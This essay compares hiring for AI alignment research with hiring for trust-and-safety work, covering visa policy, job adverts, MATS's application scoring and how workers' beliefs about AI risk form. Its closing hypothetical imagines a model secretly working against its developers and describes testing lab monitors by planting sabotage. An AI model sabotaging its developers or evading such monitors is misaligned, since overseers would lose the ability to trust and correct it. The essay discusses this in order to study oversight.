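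The reports about this cable were accurate. Reuters and Bloomberg both saw it, and the government later acknowledged it in court without releasing it. Bloomberg's *US to Boost H-1B Vetting Over Speech 'Censorship' Concerns* (2025) quotes from it. According to the Reuters account in The Jerusalem Post, consular officers had to check the CVs or LinkedIn profiles of applicants, and of family members travelling with them, for work in areas such as misinformation, content moderation, fact-checking, compliance and online safety.

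It is less clear how much an officer had to find before refusing a visa. Under the wording Reuters quoted, the officer needed evidence that the applicant was responsible for censorship or complicit in it. The US District Court for the District of Columbia, relying on an NPR report, described a broader instruction to seek a refusal once officers discovered that an applicant had done the listed kinds of work. On that reading, someone could be refused a visa for having removed spam from a marketplace.

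Later that month Rubio barred five people from the country, including Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate and was already a lawful permanent resident. Rubio did not single out any of them for work at an AI lab. But the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which has about 500 members in 47 countries, said some of its noncitizen members had narrowed their research or stopped attending conferences. It sued in March 2026.

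On 14 July Chief Judge James Boasberg suspended the policy while the case continues, finding that it probably violates the First Amendment by penalising one side of a public debate. He refused the government's request to limit any relief to the coalition's members, because the order suspends the policy itself instead of forbidding officials to apply it to particular people. The suspension therefore protects all visa applicants and holders who have done this kind of work, according to the law firm Fragomen's *Federal District Court Temporarily Stays State Department Policy on Visa Applicants* (2026). Officers can still do their general checks of applicants' social media.

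Fragomen expected the State Department to appeal. On 4 November the case was still active in the district court, which sided with the coalition in a dispute over what the stay covers, according to *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Rubio*, a record kept by the coalition's lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute. The policy is therefore suspended, but the court has not yet made a final ruling on whether it is lawful.

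If the stay ended, the policy would probably affect trust-and-safety hiring much more than alignment hiring, because the listed jobs are a trust-and-safety analyst's main qualification and usually don't appear on an alignment researcher's CV. Labs could still hire Americans and people who already have permission to work, or place staff in offices abroad, where Seema found it harder to get promoted. At least six of the 35 interviewees living in North America had come from elsewhere. It is unclear how many applicants consular officers turned away before July.

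## What each side accepts as proof of ability

Employers can't see a stranger's ability directly, so they rely on credentials, which are most useful when they are hard to get without that ability. A credential can show skill, such as being able to train a model or trace a network of fake accounts, or judgement, such as knowing which experiment is worth running or which complaint is urgent. It can also show membership, meaning that people in the field know the candidate and the candidate knows the field's ideas and vocabulary.

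Most credentials reflect a mix of skill, judgement and membership in a professional community. A paper written with a well-known alignment researcher shows that the candidate can run experiments and knows that researcher. It may also show good judgement, unless the senior author chose the question. An employer who hires because of the paper may not know which of these mattered most.

Alignment research and trust and safety have no required degree or licence like the one in medicine, so each employer has to judge minimum skill for itself. Alignment employers seem to rely mostly on public work such as papers, along with tests and references. Trust-and-safety employers rely more on years in similar jobs, partly because they have less public work to look at. For example, an investigator who broke up an extortion ring usually can't show the case file to a new employer.

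### Two adverts from Anthropic

Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Access Controls & Identity* (2026) advertises a trust-and-safety job that involves deciding what proof of identity users must provide and what evidence a blocked user needs to regain access. The table compares it with Anthropic's advert for research engineers and scientists in Alignment Science.

| | Alignment Science | Access controls enforcement |
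|---|---|---|
| Required experience | Significant software, machine-learning or research engineering; some empirical AI research; some familiarity with technical AI safety research | Trust-and-safety, integrity or risk policy work; running or checking live enforcement queues; expertise in identity or age checks; working with changing regulations; leading projects across teams |
| Other requirements | Preference for fast, collaborative projects; willingness to pick up slack; concern about AI's impacts | Comfort with data tools such as SQL; clear writing; consistent, defensible decisions on ambiguous cases |
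| Preferred experience | Research papers; language models; reinforcement learning; large shared codebases | Graduated penalties; sanctions or regional restrictions; building a team of contract reviewers; writing prompts for AI content review; a deep interest in AI safety |
| Tests | All interviews in Python | None listed |
| Salary | $350,000–$500,000 | $285,000–$330,000 |

The two jobs were on offer at about the same time. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026), a copy of the alignment advert dated 30 June, matches it in requirements and salary. The enforcement advert appeared on 13 July. Both require at least a bachelor's degree or an equivalent mix of education, training and experience.

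The alignment job pays more, but the enforcement job is arguably harder for a newcomer to qualify for. A software engineer who has spent a few months on an AI safety project could meet every alignment requirement on paper. Anthropic wants enforcement candidates to have run or checked live queues, "not only authored policy", which is hard to do without a job in trust and safety or something close to it. Anthropic also calls the enforcement requirements "minimum qualifications", but tells alignment applicants only that they "may be a good fit" if they meet theirs. It encourages people to apply for either job even if they don't meet every requirement.

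Doctorates are optional for alignment work. Anthropic tells applicants that they don't need "formal certifications or education credentials". In a somewhat older advert, Anthropic's *[Expression of Interest] Research Scientist/Engineer, Alignment Finetuning*, the company asks for a master's degree or PhD, or equivalent experience. On its careers page, Anthropic advises applicants to put independent research, a thoughtful blog post or open-source work at the top of their CV. People without degrees can follow this advice, but it suits researchers better than enforcement staff, whose best work is usually confidential.

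The interviews probably differ too. Anthropic uses live coding for technical roles and conversation for non-technical ones, which it says include policy and operations, so enforcement analysts most likely have a conversation. Candidates for both kinds of role can't use AI in take-home tests or live interviews unless the company allows it, according to Anthropic's *How to collaborate with Claude during our hiring process*.

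Other enforcement jobs call for different knowledge. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Integrity & Authenticity* (2026) covers election manipulation, influence campaigns and surveillance. Anthropic prefers candidates who have investigated such campaigns across several platforms and can trace the people behind them from public sources. The child-safety job requires direct experience with that kind of harm and with managing content review. Both jobs require SQL or a similar tool, while Python is only an advantage. Anthropic has also advertised for analysts of nuclear, chemical and biological harms. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic safety hiring targets nuclear and bio harm*, reports that the company wants real-world expertise in these fields, not coding. A chemist who knows explosives might be a stronger candidate for one of these jobs than someone with ten years in moderation.

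The best-paid access controls analyst would earn $20,000 less than the worst-paid Alignment Science researcher. The midpoint of the researcher's salary range is 38% higher than that analyst's and 60% higher than the child-safety analyst's, whose range is $245,000 to $285,000. However, the alignment finetuning advert offered $315,000 to $340,000, which overlaps with the better-paid enforcement jobs. The gap is wider at OpenAI, where the midpoint for the alignment job described earlier is more than double that for child-safety enforcement. These figures exclude equity. Alignment researchers can often get jobs building models instead, which probably pushes up their pay, so higher pay doesn't mean that a lab trusts research credentials more than casework.

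People in alignment networks hear about enforcement jobs too. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board*, for example, carried Anthropic's advert for a violence and extremism analyst, though anyone who found the job there would still have needed relevant experience to get it.

### How MATS scores an application

MATS has published the formula it used to score applicants to its empirical track for summer 2026. A language model graded each person's research skills, technical execution and soft skills against written rubrics. MATS's *Are the composite weights right?* gives the weights:

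Score = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Relevance depends on how closely the applicant's experience matches the work of the mentors they want. It is 1.0 for direct experience, 0.85 for adjacent and 0.60 for distant. Technical execution is a weighted average of machine-learning engineering (50%), software engineering (30%) and maths (20%).

For example, suppose an applicant scores 80 out of 100 for research skills, 63 for technical execution and 60 for soft skills. Technical execution contributes 22.05 points to the total and soft skills contribute 9. Research skills contribute 40 points if the applicant's experience is direct, 34 if it is adjacent and 24 if it is distant, which makes the total 71.05, 65.05 or 55.05. The same person can therefore lose 16 points because of the field in which they learned to do research.

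On MATS's actual scale of 0 to 4, the three totals would be about 2.84, 2.60 and 2.20. Figures in MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* imply that empirical applicants who reached the mentors scored about 2.5 on average. The relevance label alone could move this applicant from well above that average to well below it.

Suppose Marta has spent nine years investigating extortion and fake accounts, first at a marketplace and then at an AI lab, and has published several reports on how the groups behind them operate. A generous grader might give her 70 for research skills and 90 for soft skills. She gets 10 for machine-learning engineering, 40 for software engineering and 30 for maths, which makes 23 for technical execution. If her experience counts as distant, her total is 42.55. If she chooses mentors who study misuse, her experience might count as adjacent, for a total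 of 51.30, or direct, for 56.55. Her technical marks also limit her total. If her experience counted as distant, full marks for research and soft skills would still leave her at 53.05.

MATS chose these weights by judgement. It later used data on 480 applicants, 65 of whom mentors had ranked, to calculate which weights would best have predicted the mentors' choices. Research skills rose to 57%, maths to 23% and software engineering to 15%, while soft skills fell to 5% and machine-learning engineering to zero. Marta would score about 41 on the new weights, so switching to them wouldn't help her.

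The relevance multipliers were already close to the best available for predicting those choices, so MATS had guessed correctly how much mentors prefer familiar experience. But we can't tell from the mentors' rankings whether people with distant experience do worse research.

The score is useful for ruling people out. In MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, a randomly chosen ranked applicant from the empirical pool has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one about 82% of the time. Much of this is circular, because MATS used the score to decide who reached the mentors. Among the applicants who did reach them, the figure drops to 68%, compared with 50% by chance.

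Marta might do better on the policy or technical governance track, where MATS assesses analytical communication instead of technical execution. Her reports would be good evidence of that skill. But MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* reports that mentors ranked 39 of the 584 people who had chosen either track, or 6.7%, compared with 8.7% on the empirical track. They ranked none of the 91 applicants with low marks for research skills, so Marta would have to persuade the grader that her investigations were research.

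### A machine-learning PhD applies for an enforcement job

Suppose Owen has a doctorate in machine learning and three papers on detecting attempts to get around a model's safety training. He applies for Anthropic's access controls job. His degree exceeds the education requirement, and he can analyse data much faster than the job demands. His papers show that he writes clearly, at least for other researchers.

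The other requirements are harder for Owen to meet. He has never worked in trust and safety, run a queue of real cases or verified anyone's identity. He knows of the EU's data-protection law but has never designed a process around it. He has worked with engineers, but never on a project where lawyers wanted him to collect less data and a product manager wanted fewer users to abandon a form.

If Owen gets an interview, the outcome might depend on how he handles a case like this one. A user has failed an identity check. Her passport has expired, her payment card belongs to a reseller, and she says she needs the account to finish her dissertation. Owen would have to say what evidence should restore her access, and whether he would give the same answer to the next hundred people in her position. He might suggest measuring how many such users turn out to be fraudulent. That is sensible, but it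 could take weeks, and the user is waiting. An analyst who has run a queue would know what to ask her for today and what to tell her if she appeals.

Owen's doctorate is good evidence of skill and some evidence of judgement about research, but very little evidence of judgement in casework. He would be better suited to Anthropic's safeguards research. Marta has the opposite problem when she applies to MATS, but she can study machine learning in her own time. Owen would find it hard to practise on a live queue without a job that includes one.

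### References

MATS applicants could name up to two referees, and MATS used an AI system to sort them by background. MATS's *Do references (and their type) predict ranking?* compares how often mentors ranked applicants with and without each kind of referee:

| Referee's background | Applicants with one | Share ranked | Share ranked among everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety organisation | 250 | 19.6% | 7.2% |
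| Government or policy organisation | 147 | 12.2% | 8.3% |
| Unknown | 76 | 11.8% | 8.5% |
| Academia, AI or machine learning | 772 | 11.3% | 7.1% |
| Academia, social science, humanities or policy | 223 | 10.3% | 8.4% |
| AI industry | 324 | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Academia, other science or maths | 444 | 9.7% | 8.3% |
| Other industry | 296 | 4.4% | 9.2% |

MATS applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation did by far the best. Those with a government referee also did better than those without one, although MATS treats such references as a bad sign in its commentary. Only applicants with referees from other industries did worse than those without, and a trust-and-safety manager at a marketplace would probably count as a referee of this kind.

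The gap between 19.6% and 7.2% exaggerates how much a reference helps. MATS collected references in the second stage of the application, so people who dropped out or failed earlier often had none. Mentors ranked only 3 of the 412 applicants without a classified referee. Excluding those 412 leaves the applicants whose referees all came from elsewhere. Mentors ranked 8.9% of them, which narrows the gap from 12 percentage points to about 11.

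A bigger problem is that someone who can name a researcher at an AI safety organisation as a referee has usually worked with one, and so probably has relevant research experience, a better idea of what mentors want and perhaps a paper. Any of these could impress a mentor who never read the reference. A fairer test would compare applicants with similar experience and different referees. MATS came closer to this by looking only at empirical applicants who had reached the mentors. An AI safety referee was still the strongest sign among the references, but on its own it was only slightly better than chance at separating ranked from unranked applicants.

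The evidence that such a reference predicts good work is weaker still. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* covers 86 fellows from the cohort before summer 2026. Mentors gave an average of 7.65 out of 10 to the 32 who had a referee from an AI safety organisation, and 7.31 to the other 54. Once MATS took the reviewers' scores into account, knowing whether a fellow had such a referee did not help predict the mentors' ratings. The 40 fellows with a referee from academic machine learning averaged 7.18, about half a point less than everyone else. The sample is too small to conclude much from either difference, but the results don't support the idea that a reference from a machine-learning professor is a better predictor than one from someone else.

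MATS tells applicants that the strongest candidates tend to have credible references, and suggests publishing work partly to get them. After interviewing employers in 2025, it proposed standardised mentor evaluations. These might help fellows with little-known mentors, because employers could compare evaluations instead of judging each one by its author.

### Tests of coding and judgement

In the three cohorts before summer 2026, MATS used a commercial coding test from CodeSignal. Such a test looks fairer than a reference because it doesn't depend on whom the candidate knows. According to MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a randomly chosen applicant who got in had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant who didn't 70% to 78% of the time. But the scores didn't predict how mentors later rated the fellows. The correlations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02, where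 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

This doesn't show that coding ability is irrelevant. Mentors rated only the people MATS admitted, and MATS had turned away most of the worst coders. Someone who got in despite a poor test result probably had other strengths, which would also weaken the link between test scores and ratings. The groups were small, at 57 to 71 fellows, and the ratings were imperfect. Mentors rated fellows on four qualities, but MATS found that the four ratings mostly rose and fell together, as if each mentor had a single overall impression. Still, the same result in three cohorts is a good reason to give the test less weight, as MATS recommends.

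The rest of the application predicted mentors' ratings only somewhat better. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combined the coding test with education, experience and, for two of the cohorts, reviewers' scores. Together they accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. Most of the variation therefore came from things the application hadn't captured, such as how well the project or the mentor suited the fellow. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* identifies publication record as the most consistent predictor of both ratings and, unsurprisingly, later publications.

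Anthropic and OpenAI have their own test for the mentoring they jointly offer through MATS, a five-hour take-home exercise in research engineering. MATS's *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* reports a correlation of only 0.05 between MATS's score and the results of 87 people who took the exercise. The coding test's correlation was slightly higher, at 0.15, but with so few people both true correlations could easily be zero. All 87 had already passed several rounds of selection, so they were more alike than applicants in general. Even so, it seems someone can do well by MATS's standards and badly by the labs', or the reverse.

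MATS has also tried to test judgement by asking applicants to some mentors to assess an imaginary line of research involving nanobots. Mentors ranked 47% of the 55 applicants in the top band and 12% of the 50 in the lowest. The results had almost no correlation with MATS's main score, so the exercise probably measured something different. But mentors could see the results, so some of the gap in rankings may come from mentors trusting the test.

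The exercise was also easy to cheat on. MATS flagged 24 people for misusing AI, and their average mark was 64.2, almost the same as the top band's 64.4. Without the flag, a mentor would have had little way to tell them from the best candidates. A take-home test of judgement is weak evidence if a language model can do it for the candidate, which may be one reason employers still care so much about references.

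A place at MATS then becomes a credential too. In MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 30 respondents said the program had strengthened their résumé, nearly as many as said it had improved their skills.

### Experienced people from other fields

In interviews published in 2026, 18 professionals who had tried to move into AI safety described how employers received them. They came from areas such as law, government, healthcare, technology and operations. They had 15 years' experience on average, and some had more than 30. The interviewers also spoke to seven organisation leaders and talent specialists in the field.

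Most of the interviewees had come forward after an earlier article by the same team about problems with hiring in AI safety, so people with bad experiences were probably overrepresented. The interviews covered AI safety organisations in general, and many of the jobs were in operations or management. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what would happen to Marta at an alignment non-profit than at a lab's trust-and-safety team, where the hiring manager may well have done the same job as Marta.

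Three organisations admitted they had trouble interpreting credentials from outside the field. Nine candidates didn't know which signals counted. One, with ten years in product management, was told to show initiative by building something, but nobody could tell them what kind of project would impress anyone. Another kept rewriting the same experience, depending on whether an employer seemed to care more about competence or commitment to the cause.

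Employers weren't always sure what they wanted either. One organisation asked a talent specialist to screen people for taste, judgement and a distinctive online presence, but didn't define any of these qualities. Five people on the hiring side described questions that rewarded familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended or which terms they knew. A public-health manager could do badly on such questions and still be very good at running an organisation in a crisis.

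Seven interviewees complained about the lack of useful feedback. Without it, a rejected candidate can't tell whether they lack a skill or have described it badly. Anthropic tells applicants that it can't give feedback on CVs or interviews, and large companies have similar policies.

The employers reasonably replied that one of them had received 670 applications for a single job, that recruiters were seeing CVs that matched the advert too neatly to be believed, and that some applicants couldn't discuss the experience they had listed. Genuine experience could also mislead. One organisation found that people with impressive operations careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well because they set priorities, worked thoroughly and thought for themselves.

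This is a good reason to use work trials, but not to ignore outside experience. In the same trial, candidates with impressive CVs did poorly, and one whom a CV screen might have rejected did well. The trial also has to resemble the job. One interviewee described a test that measured different skills from those the job advert had emphasised.

Trials also take a lot of candidates' time. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. The stages included two work tests, which took eight hours in total, and then a work trial. People with savings or a patient employer can manage this more easily than others.

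One interviewee suggested learning from the Presidential Management Fellowship, a former US government program. Graduates in any subject took a single assessment of their writing and analysis, and every federal agency accepted the result. The fellows then had two paid years to find out whether the work suited them. AI safety organisations would find this harder to arrange because, unlike federal agencies, they are separate employers and would first have to agree on what the assessment should measure.

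## Selection: hiring people who already hold a view

Employers use credentials to judge ability, but some of the same filters also sort applicants by what they believe about AI. That sorting could explain why alignment researchers and trust-and-safety staff see the dangers differently, without anyone changing their mind at work. The argument runs as follows:

1. People who apply for alignment work already hold different beliefs about AI from people who apply for trust-and-safety work.
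2. Fellowships and employers favour applicants with the beliefs typical of their own field.
3. So the two groups would think differently even if the jobs taught them nothing.

This is probably right, but the evidence is much better for alignment than for trust and safety.

### Beliefs before hiring

Most AI researchers don't share the alignment field's main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 4,260 people who had recently posted AI papers online and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, and 4% gave an answer the team classed as alignment and control. Malicious use (11%) and misuse (10%) were much more common answers. The average AI researcher's main worry is therefore closer to a trust-and-safety analyst's than to an alignment researcher's.

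People outside the 3% may still take extinction seriously, even if they worry more about something else, such as disinformation. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. AI has changed a great deal since O'Donovan's team collected its answers in June and July 2024, and opinions may have too. Fewer than one in ten of the people the team invited took part.

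Alignment researchers appear to hold quite different views from AI researchers in general. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop surveyed about 125 of them in spring 2024 (*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development, and most doubted that current research was on track to solve alignment. Only 9% of O'Donovan's respondents thought the risks of AI outweighed the benefits. The two surveys asked different questions, but alignment researchers are very unlikely to be a random sample of AI researchers.

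It is less clear that they held these views before they were hired. Berg's team surveyed people who already worked in the field, about 40% of them for two years or more, so some may have been persuaded on the job. The team found nearly all of them by posting on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. People outside those communities were unlikely to see the survey, so it can't be used to estimate how many alignment researchers belong to them. Staff from OpenAI and Anthropic replied, but so did people from many small non-profits and training programs.

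The team's organisation, AE Studio, also surveyed about 250 effective altruists who did no technical alignment work. About 80% of them were politically progressive, compared with 55% of the alignment researchers. The effective altruists also put more weight on compassion, and they rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. An employer who treats involvement in effective altruism as a sign of deep concern about AI will sometimes be wrong.

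For trust and safety, the evidence is mostly about motives. The people Shulruff and Menking interviewed wanted to protect users and enjoyed the intellectual challenge. Someone with those motives could be very afraid of rogue AI or could never have thought about it. A researcher would have to ask alignment and trust-and-safety applicants the same questions about AI to find out how much their views differ before they are hired.

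### MATS's risk-ranking question

MATS has a question that would do. It asked its summer 2026 applicants to rank a set of AI risks, and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. The aim was to find out whether people were working on AI safety "for the right reasons". MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides 2,199 applicants into fifths by score:

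| Applicants by score | Average score | Invited to a work test or interview | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 40.5 | 15.8% | 3.8% |
| Second | 57.9 | 18.5% | 5.3% |
| Middle | 69.7 | 26.1% | 8.4% |
| Fourth | 81.2 | 26.9% | 10.5% |
| Highest fifth | 94.8 | 30.7% | 15.1% |

Mentors ranked people in the highest fifth about four times as often as people in the lowest. MATS summarizes the relationship with the area under the curve (AUC), the same statistic used for the earlier comparisons of ranked and unranked applicants. The AUC is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

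The AUC here was 0.646, so a randomly chosen ranked applicant would outscore a randomly chosen unranked one about 65% of the time. But the percentages in the table imply that about 40 of the roughly 188 ranked applicants scored in the lowest two-fifths.

This doesn't show that anyone rewarded applicants for their beliefs, because the score may partly measure knowledge. An applicant who recently took BlueDot's course might reproduce the reference ranking without agreeing with it. Another who has worried for years about a dictator using AI to seize power might score badly because MATS ranked that risk lower.

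Only 21% of the 111 experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas like this. A mentor who prefers applicants who know the literature would therefore probably end up with fellows who worry more than average, even without meaning to select for concern.

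The score also seems to reflect more than belief. Many low scorers never reached the mentors, and the formula MATS used to cut applicants from the empirical track doesn't include the risk ranking. They probably did worse on something else, such as research skills or relevant experience.

Among the 791 empirical applicants who reached the mentors, the AUC was lower, at 0.612. MATS treats this as a substantial drop, but the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.607 to 0.688 for the full pool and 0.562 to 0.661 for the last stage). The score may have been nearly as predictive at the last stage as in the full pool.

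Simpler measures of involvement were worse predictors. The number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in had an AUC of only 0.525, and the length of their involvement had an AUC of 0.597. Mentors don't seem to have judged applicants by how many courses they had taken. Having a referee from an AI safety organisation was associated with a much bigger difference, as the figures on references showed.

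MATS recommends keeping the question because it takes little effort to ask, though it warns in its overall summary against trusting the score blindly. In an internal memo, Chris Ackerman argues for filtering fellows more strictly on their commitment to AI safety. The analysis can't show whether that would help, because MATS had no mentor ratings for the summer 2026 fellows when it ran the numbers and so couldn't check whether high scorers did better research.

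### What trust-and-safety employers select for

Trust-and-safety employers might select for a wish to protect users, tolerance of disturbing material, even-handedness and legal caution. Adverts and interviews offer some evidence on each, but nothing as precise as MATS's scores.

The evidence for selection is strongest for the wish to protect users. Skeadas, Louie and Roberts (2026), in *Examining Moral Injury in the Trust and Safety Profession*, write that trust-and-safety teams often attract people with ethical motives. They also describe many veterans and people from military intelligence in the field, and compare the sense of purpose in trust and safety with the sense of duty in police and military work. Few of Shulruff and Menking's interviewees mentioned such a background. Most of those interviewees had long careers in the field, so some may have come to care about users through the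 work, and colleagues who never cared may have left.

People partly select themselves for tolerance of disturbing material. Anthropic's warning lets child-safety applicants rule themselves out. But Columbia Journalism Review's *Black in Moderation* lists inadequate warnings about content among the problems that need more study. Without adequate warning, people find out only on the job whether they can bear the material, and some of them leave. The staff who remain may look as if the company had hired them for their toughness.

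The need for even-handedness could count against candidates with strong views. Shulruff and Menking list seeking multiple perspectives among the profession's main skills, and Anthropic asks enforcement analysts for consistent, defensible decisions on ambiguous cases. An analyst convinced that political deepfakes are the greatest danger of our time might remove clumsy satire that the policy allows, so a manager might prefer someone with milder views. It is unclear how often managers choose on this basis.

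The evidence that labs select for legal caution is the weakest. Anthropic wants its access controls analyst to have worked with changing regulations, but someone can know the rules without being cautious by temperament. A company can also get caution by sending difficult cases to its lawyers.

At Anthropic, selection may make alignment researchers and trust-and-safety staff more alike. The company asks alignment applicants to care about AI's impacts, and lists a deep interest in AI safety as an advantage for the access controls job. If hiring managers give weight to both criteria, they will favour people with similar concerns for both jobs.

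### How much difference the filter makes

Even if applicants differ and employers favour the typical views of their field, the effect could be small. By a rough estimate from MATS's figures, the average score was about 69 for all applicants and 77 for those whom mentors ranked, so the whole selection process raised it by about 8 points. This estimate treats everyone in a fifth as having that fifth's average score.

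Suppose trust-and-safety applicants answered the same question and averaged 50, an invented figure. The gap between them and the people MATS's mentors ranked would be 27 points, and 19 of those would be there before MATS rejected anyone. A lab's own hiring might add a few more. If the real numbers are similar, who applies explains more of the gap than selection does, and a lab that wanted a wider range of views on its alignment team should start by advertising in different places.

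### The case for values screening

Values screening deliberately favours worried applicants, which MATS's mentors may have done without meaning to. Kidd, now MATS's chief executive, thinks how useful screening is depends on the job. In his view, many posts in human resources, finance, law, marketing and facilities don't require deep commitment to the mission, while leaders and people who work independently benefit greatly from it.

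One reason to screen is that hiring mistakes are a serious problem when there are few senior researchers to supervise anyone, as MATS found in its 2025 interviews. This is a good reason to choose carefully, but it isn't obviously a reason to ask about beliefs. A junior researcher who can't debug an experiment will take up as much of a supervisor's time whether or not they share the team's fears.

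Some of the experienced professionals interviewed for *New talent is coming to AI safety* described employers who would rather leave a job unfilled than risk hiring the wrong person. They contrasted this with the field's willingness to take risks when making grants. A commenter on the article who had worked in regulated financial services wrote that employers there accept the occasional bad hire as a normal part of business and see an unfilled post as the bigger risk.

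Another worry is that people will use alignment training to get jobs making models more capable. Only one of the 72 alumni in MATS's 2024 survey reported working on capabilities, though MATS later listed two more who had replied late. Two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from an enormous body of text, and one of those two also worked on alignment. The numbers are small, but alumni who had moved into capabilities work may have been less keen to reply. The 2025 survey covered types of employer, so its results can't separate a lab's safety staff from its model builders.

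Screening for concern about AI probably wouldn't stop researchers from moving into capabilities work. Berg and colleagues found that alignment researchers generally disagreed with the claim that nobody should do alignment research that might advance capabilities, and didn't see alignment and capabilities work as mutually exclusive. A worried researcher might join a pretraining team because she wants careful people to build the models. A fellowship that wants to keep people out of capabilities work would learn more by asking applicants which jobs they would accept.

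The best argument for screening is that success in alignment is hard to measure. Nobody can directly observe how much a project has reduced the risk of catastrophe, and Kidd points out that short-term measures may be very misleading. A researcher who only wants a good career might choose work that produces papers quickly, while one who cares about the result has a reason to abandon a publishable project that isn't helping. *Talent, value alignment and scaling the animal movement*, written about animal charities, makes a similar case for hiring committed people where work is ambiguous and hard to monitor, and adds that they are often more willing to challenge bad decisions.

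But someone who cares a lot can still be wrong about what helps, and may find it harder to admit that three years of work achieved nothing. Curiosity and professional pride can also keep people honest. The argument is strongest for people who choose their own research questions, and much weaker for an engineer whose tool either works or doesn't.

### The case against

People who share beliefs tend to overlook the same problems. Suppose three reviewers each miss a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If they picked up the same blind spot from a course they all took, all three will miss it 20% of the time. Transformer raises a similar concern about the field as a whole, which built its own intellectual ecosystem and may have lost some of academia's strengths. Accusations of groupthink reflect this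 concern.

Screening for a shared view is also difficult when people misjudge what their colleagues think. In AE Studio's survey, alignment researchers generally did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years, but thought most of their colleagues did. They also wrongly assumed that their colleagues saw safety and capability work as incompatible. An interviewer who screens for what they think the team believes could be testing for an opinion that most of the team rejects.

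Defenders of screening could point out that people who agree about the danger still differ in other ways. MATS found that mentors in interpretability put a lot of weight on maths and research skills, while those working on control and oversight favoured software engineering and soft skills. That variety helps with some mistakes, but it doesn't help if the mathematician and the engineer both start from the same wrong assumption about how a dangerous model would behave.

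Applicants can also learn the right answers. MATS has published its finding that people who match the reference order do better, so later applicants have a reason to find out the order. Some employers ask about community events and vocabulary, and those questions are just as easy to prepare for.

Employers could instead look at what applicants have done. MATS suggests replacing its checklist of past involvement with a question about what applicants have built, published or contributed. The article on animal charities suggests looking at volunteering, courses and personal giving, though it calls these imperfect signs. Years of unpaid work are hard to fake, but not everyone can afford them. Three of the professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* said they could pay for their own move into the field but knew others who couldn't.

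A strict screen would also exclude many experts. At most about 7% of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues' survey named existential risk or alignment and control as their main worry, so a lab that required one of those answers would rule out more than nine in ten AI researchers before looking at their work.

Assumptions about people's backgrounds can have the same effect. A public-health worker with over 20 years' experience, commenting on *New talent is coming to AI safety*, had heard from several people that former government employees were too rigid and rule-bound for AI safety. The commenter replied that public health often means tackling completely new problems with too little information. Seven of the professionals interviewed for the article had come to feel they couldn't keep trying to enter the field.

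Employers with hundreds of applicants can turn most of them away and still hire someone good. Kidd says MATS hires only about 2% of applicants even for operations jobs. The loss from hiring only people who already hold a view is therefore most serious where skills are scarce, for example among senior engineers who can build a safety technique into a working product. Kidd hopes that AI safety will become a "much broader church".

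### An excellent researcher who thinks catastrophe is remote

Suppose Ingrid is the best applicant for a job building monitors at an AI lab. She thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that any model she tests will be secretly working against its developers. She has read the arguments for a higher figure and finds them unconvincing. She wants the job because she enjoys looking for rare behaviour in enormous logs.

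A researcher's opinion makes no difference to much of her work. If she builds a monitor, her colleagues can plant sabotage in a test and see whether the monitor catches it. Anyone on the team, including the most anxious, can check the result.

Ingrid's opinion matters more when the evidence is ambiguous. Suppose a model behaves in an odd way that is five times as likely if it is working against its developers as if it has a harmless bug. Under Bayes' rule, the odds of sabotage should rise fivefold. A colleague who started at 10% and updated correctly would now put the probability at about 36%, and might spend a week investigating. Ingrid, updating just as correctly from 0.1%, would reach about 0.5%, and might record a bug and move on.

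A team of people like Ingrid could miss a real warning, while a team of people like her colleague would spend many weeks chasing bugs. The lab can reduce the problem by deciding in advance which results need an investigation, whoever finds them. If it does, rejecting Ingrid for this job because of her beliefs would be a mistake.

The lab would have more reason to hesitate if her job were to decide alone what the team studies for the next two years, or whether a warning should delay a release. No quick test can check those decisions, and they depend heavily on how likely she thinks a catastrophe is.

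Either way, the interviewers should ask Ingrid why she thinks the risk is remote. Some applicants won't have come across the arguments, and may change their minds once they read them. Ingrid probably won't change her mind, but the team might learn from her objections which of its assumptions to test.

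## Socialisation: what training and daily work teach

If the lab hires Ingrid, she may not stay a sceptic. She will have lunch with people who think catastrophe is likely and spend her days looking for signs of sabotage. After two years she might put the chance that a model is secretly working against its developers at 5%, up from 0.1%. Her anxiety would then come from working at the lab, not from how the lab selects researchers.

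Ingrid's colleagues might have persuaded her, which would be a community effect. The work itself might also have changed her mind, which would be a task effect and would happen even if she worked alone. A manager who wanted to preserve her scepticism could seat her with other sceptics if her colleagues were the cause, but would have to change her duties if the work was. Ingrid might also have caught a model sabotaging a test, which should worry anyone, whatever their colleagues think.

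### What fellows learn from their mentors

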